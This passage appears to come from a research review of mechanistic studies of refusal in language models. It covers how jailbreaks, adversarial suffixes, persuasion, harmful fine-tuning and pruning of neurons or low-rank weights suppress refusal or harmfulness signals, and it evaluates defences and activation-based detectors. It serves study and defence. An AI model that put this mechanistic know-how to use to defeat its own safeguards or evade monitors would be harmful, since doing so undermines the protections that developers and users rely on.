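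### What different jailbreaks suppress

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a jailbreak could interfere with either, and Zhao and colleagues found examples of both. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes reduced the harmfulness signal so much that the model internally represented the request as harmless.

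*Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports that subtracting one jailbreak type's average effect on the activations also counters other types, and it emphasises what jailbreaks have in common. To measure how much this transfer depends on harmfulness, the researchers repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the subtracted vector. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

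| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The harmfulness component accounts for about 70% of the vector's advantage over a random one in the two Vicuna models, about half in Qwen, and almost none in MPT. Suppressing harmfulness is therefore an important shared mechanism in most of these models, but not the only one. The jailbreaks that reduced the harmfulness signal most were also not the most successful. The Qwen figures are less certain because subtracting the vectors lowered that model's MMLU score by up to 16 points, and a damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer for other reasons.

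These results are more compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues than they first appear. Both studies looked at the end of the instruction, but *Understanding Jailbreak Success* tested whether the harmfulness signal falls, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether the request still looks more harmful than harmless. For example, if any score above 5 counts as harmful, a request whose score falls from 10 to 6 still counts as harmful.

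A shared mechanism may still not explain why a particular jailbreak worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that explanations should be specific to each prompt. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It looks for a short list of changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring back the refusal. Each change affects one token and one sparse-autoencoder direction v, and LOCA estimates its effect as

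effect ≈ (g · v) × ((x_plain − x_jailbreak) · v)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the KL divergence between the model's first-word probabilities on the two prompts changes with small changes to that token's activation. If g · v is −0.3 and the activations differ by 2 along v, the predicted change in the divergence is −0.6, so the probabilities on the jailbreak prompt should move closer to those on the refused prompt. LOCA makes the best change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

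In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction in the early layers, then shifted towards template tokens and punctuation by the middle layers, which fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found. For one role-play jailbreak, two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code.

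Kumar and Ahuja count a refusal as restored when the first word of the answer matches the first word of the original refusal, though they checked some full answers separately. They also found many features in early layers hard to interpret. In the role-play example, one of the changes that restored refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Even if the list of changes differs from one jailbreak to the next, the changes could all act on the same refusal signal in later layers.

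### Signals that survive a successful jailbreak

Yin and colleagues measured how much refusal-related activity remains in the middle layers when a jailbreak succeeds. They averaged the absolute values of the attention heads' activations, then repeated the measurement after suppressing the safety-aligned heads, whose signal grows under a jailbreak.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
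| Harmful request that the model refused | 0.397 | 0.0086 |
| Successful jailbreak | 0.222 | 0.0062 |
| Successful jailbreak with safety-aligned heads suppressed | 0.181 | 0.0053 |

The jailbreaks had already reduced the activity by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. Suppressing these heads lowered the remaining activity by 18% and 14% respectively, so the heads help to sustain it, but most of it has other sources.

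The average also uses absolute values, so a head that pushes against refusal raises it as much as one that supports refusal equally strongly. The comparison doesn't include harmless requests, which would show how much activity is present without any harm to detect. A control that suppresses randomly chosen heads would help too, since suppressing any group of earlier heads might reduce activity later in the model.

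Yin and colleagues also divided each head's signal between the words of the original harmful request and the words that the jailbreak had added. The safety-aligned and compromised heads responded about equally to the harmful request, but the added words raised the signal in the safety-aligned heads and lowered it in the compromised ones. Some of the activity that survives in the safety-aligned heads may therefore be a reaction to the jailbreak's wording rather than a lasting record of the harmful request.

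Either kind of signal could help detect jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads the activations that best separate harmful from harmless requests, whichever heads they come from. It needs one pass through the model and no further training. They scored it on ten datasets by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

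Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches. On Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Treating Llama-3's own refusals as the detector gave 0.797. On Llama-2-7B, the detector's average was lower, at 0.752, but still above the 0.664 from that model's refusals.

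In all seven models tested, internal activations identified harmful requests better than the model's refusals did. This supports the idea that models detect harm in some requests they don't refuse. The detector worked best on Llama-3-8B, the only model on which it beat WildGuard.

Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result with a detector based on the harmfulness direction. On Qwen2, it caught 75.0% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On jailbreak templates, it caught only 53.5%, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. Training the models to comply with harmful requests stopped them from refusing but barely changed the harmfulness signal. The signal can therefore be useful to a monitor even when it has little influence on the model's answer.

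### Feed-forward layers, neurons and weights

The experiments of Yin and colleagues cover only attention heads and leave out the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

feed-forward(x) = Σ_j a_j w_j

Here a_j is neuron j's activation at the current token, and w_j is the fixed vector it writes. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scores neurons as it scores heads, by projecting what they write onto the refusal direction r̂. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and w_j · r̂ is 0.2, it adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the refusal signal.

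The paper argues that neurons can't detect which token is harmful, because each works on one token at a time, and that they must transform and stabilise signals already in the residual stream. A neuron can respond to a dangerous word at that word's own position, so the claim is too strong if it rules this out. But many requests are harmful only because of how their words combine, and a neuron can respond to the combination only after attention has brought the information together.

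Interventions on weights provide evidence of a different kind. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that they could weaken a model's safety behaviour by removing a sparse set of neurons or low-rank parts of its weight matrices, while preserving its general usefulness. The idea behind the low-rank method is that any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

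W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along v_i and writes a proportional amount along u_i. A low-rank change alters only a few of these pieces. In an attention layer's output matrix, one piece can draw on many heads, so it need not correspond to any particular head. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the refusal direction from the residual stream is equivalent to a rank-one change in every matrix that writes to the stream, in both attention and feed-forward layers.

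More recent work gives feed-forward layers a larger role. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models and found, in two model families, that the transferable refusal behaviour lay mainly in the feed-forward layers, especially layers 8 to 11. This agrees with the attention swap by Zhou and colleagues, which left an aligned model's refusals almost intact. The paper distinguishes where the relevant information is stored from how the model computes a refusal. A transplanted feed-forward layer might still depend on heads that the receiving model already had.

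Alignment training may also reuse existing neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal-related neurons already exist after pre-training, and that alignment mainly changes when they become active.

Researchers could compare attention heads and feed-forward layers more directly by removing the refusal direction from the output of one at a time. If refusal survived only when the feed-forward layers could still write along the direction, those layers would be the main immediate source of refusal. Heads could still supply them with information about harm in another form, so the experiment would also need to trace the inputs to those layers.

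## Can defences built on heads and sinks make refusal more robust?

If refusal is fragile because it depends on a few attention heads, spreading it over many heads should make a model harder to jailbreak. If harmful behaviour depends on how heads use attention sinks, changing that use should protect refusal. Defences built on these ideas therefore test the claims about where refusal is located, but imperfectly, because retraining changes many things in a model at once and a defence can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind.

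### Dropping heads during training

Huang and colleagues found that refusal collapsed when they masked about 50 heads, and they suspected that jailbreak prompts exploit this reliance on a small number of heads. In Llama-2, the summed RDSHA scores of the top eight heads were lower on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests. If they chose those heads for their high scores on the plain requests, some of the drop would appear with any change of prompt. But different attacks weakened different heads, which suggests that a model with more heads supporting refusal would be harder to break.

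Their remedy is attention-head dropout, which switches off random heads during training so that the model can't rely on any particular one. Developers don't publish their safety-training data, so the researchers retrained four finished chat models:

1. They gave each model 256 harmful instructions and recorded its own answers, which for these models are normally refusals.
2. They also recorded its answers to harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.
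3. While the model trained on the harmful instructions, they dropped each head in every layer with a probability of one half. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average output the same.
4. While it trained on the harmless instructions, they left every head on, so that it would keep its usual answers.
5. After training, they left all the heads on.

The training minimises

0.2 × L(harmful, half the heads dropped) + 0.8 × L(harmless, all heads on)

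where L is the average of −log p(recorded answer | instruction).

To see why this favours spreading, suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 5. Model A gets a signal of 10 from one head, and model B gets 1 from each of ten heads. Both refuse when all their heads are on. Under dropout, model A's signal is either 20 or 0, so it fails to refuse half the time. Model B fails only when fewer than three of its ten heads remain, which has a probability of

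(1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

Lowering the threshold can also reduce the loss. If model B's threshold were 2 instead of 5, the model would fail only when all ten heads dropped out, about 0.1% of the time. This would make it more robust without further spreading, but it would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

After this retraining, masking heads weakens refusal more gradually, but this could be because the model has practised working with missing heads. Jailbreak prompts leave every head on, so they are a better test of spreading refusal across heads. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after retraining. The two AutoDAN attacks evolve readable prompts, SI-GCG builds adversarial suffixes, and the adaptive attack uses a random search guided by the model's output probabilities.

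| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The rates fell to near zero in almost every case. The main exception was Qwen2 under AutoDAN-HGA. General ability changed little. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on the ARC science questions.

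The models also didn't become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1%. The rate fell from 62.6% to 60.2% in Llama-3 and from 14.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2, and hardly moved in Qwen. This is evidence that the models' general threshold for refusal didn't fall.

### Did spreading cause the improvement?

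Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals. The retrained models had gone through the harmful instructions ten times, so they had more safety training as well as dropout. Without a control trained on the same data with every head on, the improvement can't be attributed to spreading refusal across heads.

The training in this control could make refusals more confident, even though the models trained on their own answers, which they already found likely. Suppose a model chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure", and training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.9 to 0.999. The difference between the two logits rises from ln 9 (about 2.2) to ln 999 (about 6.9). A jailbreak that lowers the difference by 4 would work before the training and fail afterwards, even if the same heads produced the refusal.

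The researchers mention that lower dropout rates could cause overfitting and damage the models' general abilities, but they give no attack results for those rates. The case for dropout would be much stronger if resistance to jailbreaks increased with the dropout rate while the data stayed the same. To show that spreading out refusal was the reason, they would also need to find that the models whose refusal was most spread out resisted best.

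It is also unclear how strongly the attacks tested the defence. Huang and colleagues state that they ran the attacks' official code with its original settings, but they don't specify whether it searched for new prompts against the retrained models. Prompts optimised against the original models might fail on almost any altered version. Even a new search with those settings would be weaker than an attack designed to defeat the defence.

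The researchers' method of judging success could also understate the remaining risk. AutoDAN used its original text-matching check during the search, and Llama Guard 3 then judged the final answers. If the search stopped as soon as an answer passed the text check, an evasive answer could end it early. Llama Guard would then count the attack as a failure, although a longer search might have succeeded. This could affect the original models too, but it would matter more for a retrained model that gave more evasive answers.

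Srivastava and Panda's results also hint that spreading helps. Of three models, Gemma-2-9B was the most resistant to having its attention to the system prompt redirected, and that attention was also spread most widely across layers. Three models can't establish a cause, especially when they also differ in their tokenizers, pre-training data and alignment training. If spread and resistance were unrelated, the same model would still come first on both one time in three. The other two models don't fit the pattern, since Mistral's top heads cover more layers than Llama-3's but Mistral was no more resistant.

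### A penalty on sink attention

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal. Some companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and a small share of harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by changing how heads use attention sinks. They don't test their defence on jailbreak prompts, so it addresses a different problem from the suppression of suffix tokens described earlier.

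They define the sink as the token that receives the most attention across all heads, which is usually the first. A head's sink value, α_h, is the average attention that the other tokens give it. The researchers measure this on harmful requests followed by harmful answers and on harmful requests followed by refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

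A head with a sink value of 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals has a divergence of +0.07. The divergence is positive for about half the heads and negative for the other half. Liu and colleagues propose that the sign separates the heads that learn harmful behaviour during fine-tuning from those that support refusal.

An even split is weak evidence for two functional groups, because any measure that varies randomly around zero would also split the heads evenly. The researchers also sorted heads by how much longer their activation vectors were on harmful answers than on refusals. This split was roughly even too, but it put 508 heads in the opposite group from sink divergence. That is about half the total, which is what we would expect if the two measures were unrelated.

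The measure may also reflect features of the answers unrelated to harm. When a harmful answer and a refusal follow the same request, attention at the request's tokens is identical because tokens can't attend to later ones, so any difference must come from the answers, including their length. A head that spreads its attention evenly across tokens gives the first token less attention on average in a longer text, and the researchers don't describe matching the answers by length.

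Their evidence linking the groups to harm is limited. With Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between safety data and the customer's data, raising the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 50% increased the number of positive heads from 553 to 580. The researchers also masked heads from each group, but they report the result inconsistently. They write in a figure caption and the summary that masking positive heads made the model less harmful, but in the main description of the experiment they write that it made the model more harmful.

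The defence adds a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

loss = task loss + λ × (1/H) Σ_h max(0, d_h)

H is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only positive divergences count, so if three heads have divergences of 0.004, −0.010 and 0.002, the average penalty is 0.002, and with λ = 300 it adds 0.6 to the loss. The company computes the penalty from its own collection of harmful answers and refusals, so it doesn't have to find the harmful examples in the customer's data.

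In the main test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest GSM8K maths problems. They then used a classifier to measure the share of harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful instructions.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of six other defences | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

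Maths accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning in Gemma and Qwen, and rose from 64.7% to 68.5% in Llama-3. The advantage also held on other sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, Llama-3 gave harmful answers 9.5% of the time with Surgery, compared with 20.8% for the best alternative. These measures can't show whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

A stronger penalty generally gave better protection in Llama-3. The share of harmful answers was 25.0% with λ = 0.1, 10.7% with λ = 10 and 8.9% with λ = 300. The penalty therefore contributes to the effect, but not necessarily by protecting the model from the customer's harmful examples. Surgery reduced harmful answers from 15.1% to 5.5% even when the customer's data contained no harmful examples. The penalty also gives the model extra safety training, because it uses harmful answers and refusals at every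 step.

Sinks also do not seem essential. When Liu and colleagues penalised the difference in activation length instead, the best result in Llama-3 was 9.4%, which was worse than Surgery by five answers in 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Gemma, the gap was larger (11.6% against 8.2% for Surgery), but the alternative had better maths accuracy (81.0% against 77.1%). Much of the benefit may come from training heads to respond differently to harmful answers and refusals, whether the penalty measures this through sinks or activation length.

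The penalty also acted on nearly the whole model. After training, only 30 heads in Llama-3 still had a positive divergence. With so many heads affected, the defence's success is weak evidence about whether a particular group of heads had been responsible for harmful behaviour. A useful control would reverse the sign of the penalty, pushing heads towards positive divergence. If that protected the model equally well, the sign of the divergence would not explain the defence.

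Surgery is also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. At ten times the usual rate, Llama-3 trained with Surgery gave harmful answers 23.3% of the time and solved 6.2% of the maths problems. With AsFT, a defence that restricts the direction of weight changes, it gave harmful answers 19.3% of the time and solved 71.7% of the problems.

### Strengthening attention in guard models

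Guard models, such as Llama Guard, label text as safe or unsafe instead of refusing, so experiments on them give only indirect evidence about where refusal is located. But these experiments can test whether a small group of heads carries information about harm to where a model makes its decision.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of harmful passages that the guard models caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. The main problem was therefore the amount of harmless text around the passage rather than length itself.

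They then looked for heads that pick out the harmful passage, using the attention from the last token, where the guard model makes its decision:

selectivity = (attention to passage / tokens in passage) / (attention to filler / tokens in filler)

In each of six guard models, Chen and colleagues kept the 5% of heads that ranked highest for selectivity across all text lengths. Selectivity is a head's attention per token to a passage, divided by its attention per token to filler. Measuring attention per token keeps a long passage from scoring highly just because of its length. They also expect the ratio to exclude heads that attend mainly to a sink, but it doesn't guarantee this. For example, a head that gives 99.8% of its attention to a sink, 0.1% to a ten-token passage and 0.1% to 1,000 tokens of filler would still have a selectivity of 100.

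These heads mostly existed before the guard models received their safety training. In all six models, the ranking of heads by attention to the passage correlated at 0.74 or more with the ranking in the model the guard was built from. Training made the leading heads more dominant instead of creating new ones. This agrees with the result of the attention swap in the Llama-2 family.

To test whether the heads affect the decision, the researchers multiplied their attention to the passage by m and rescaled the weights to sum to one. If a head originally gave the passage a share A of its attention, the new share is

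mA / (1 + (m − 1)A)

With A = 0.02 and m = 8, the share rises to 0.14. Before the change, the guard models caught 47.8% of the harmful passages in texts of about 8,000 words or more. Multiplying the selected heads' attention by two, four and eight raised this rate by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same changes to an equal number of random heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

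The steady increase is good evidence that the selected heads help the models detect harm. The random-head control is less convincing, because multiplication has little effect on a head that barely attends to the passage. If A is 0.001, multiplying by eight raises the share by only 0.007, compared with 0.12 for the selected head in the example. A fairer control would raise attention by the same amount in both groups of heads.

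The selected heads also account for only part of the problem. When the guard models could attend to just the harmful passage and their own template, they caught 70.2%, a gain of 22.5 points. Strengthening the heads achieved a little over a quarter of that gain.

Multiplying attention to the passage requires knowing where it is, so a deployed guard model can't use this method. Chen and colleagues instead sharpened the selected heads' attention with the same kind of rescaling as the *Attention Slipping* defence, which needs no labels. This raised the six models' average detection score across five benchmarks from 61.8 to 74.3. Splitting the text into short pieces and raising an alarm if the model flagged any of them worked better, with an average of 83.6, and required no knowledge of the heads. However, sharpening requires less computation than splitting, and only a little more than running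 the guard model once.
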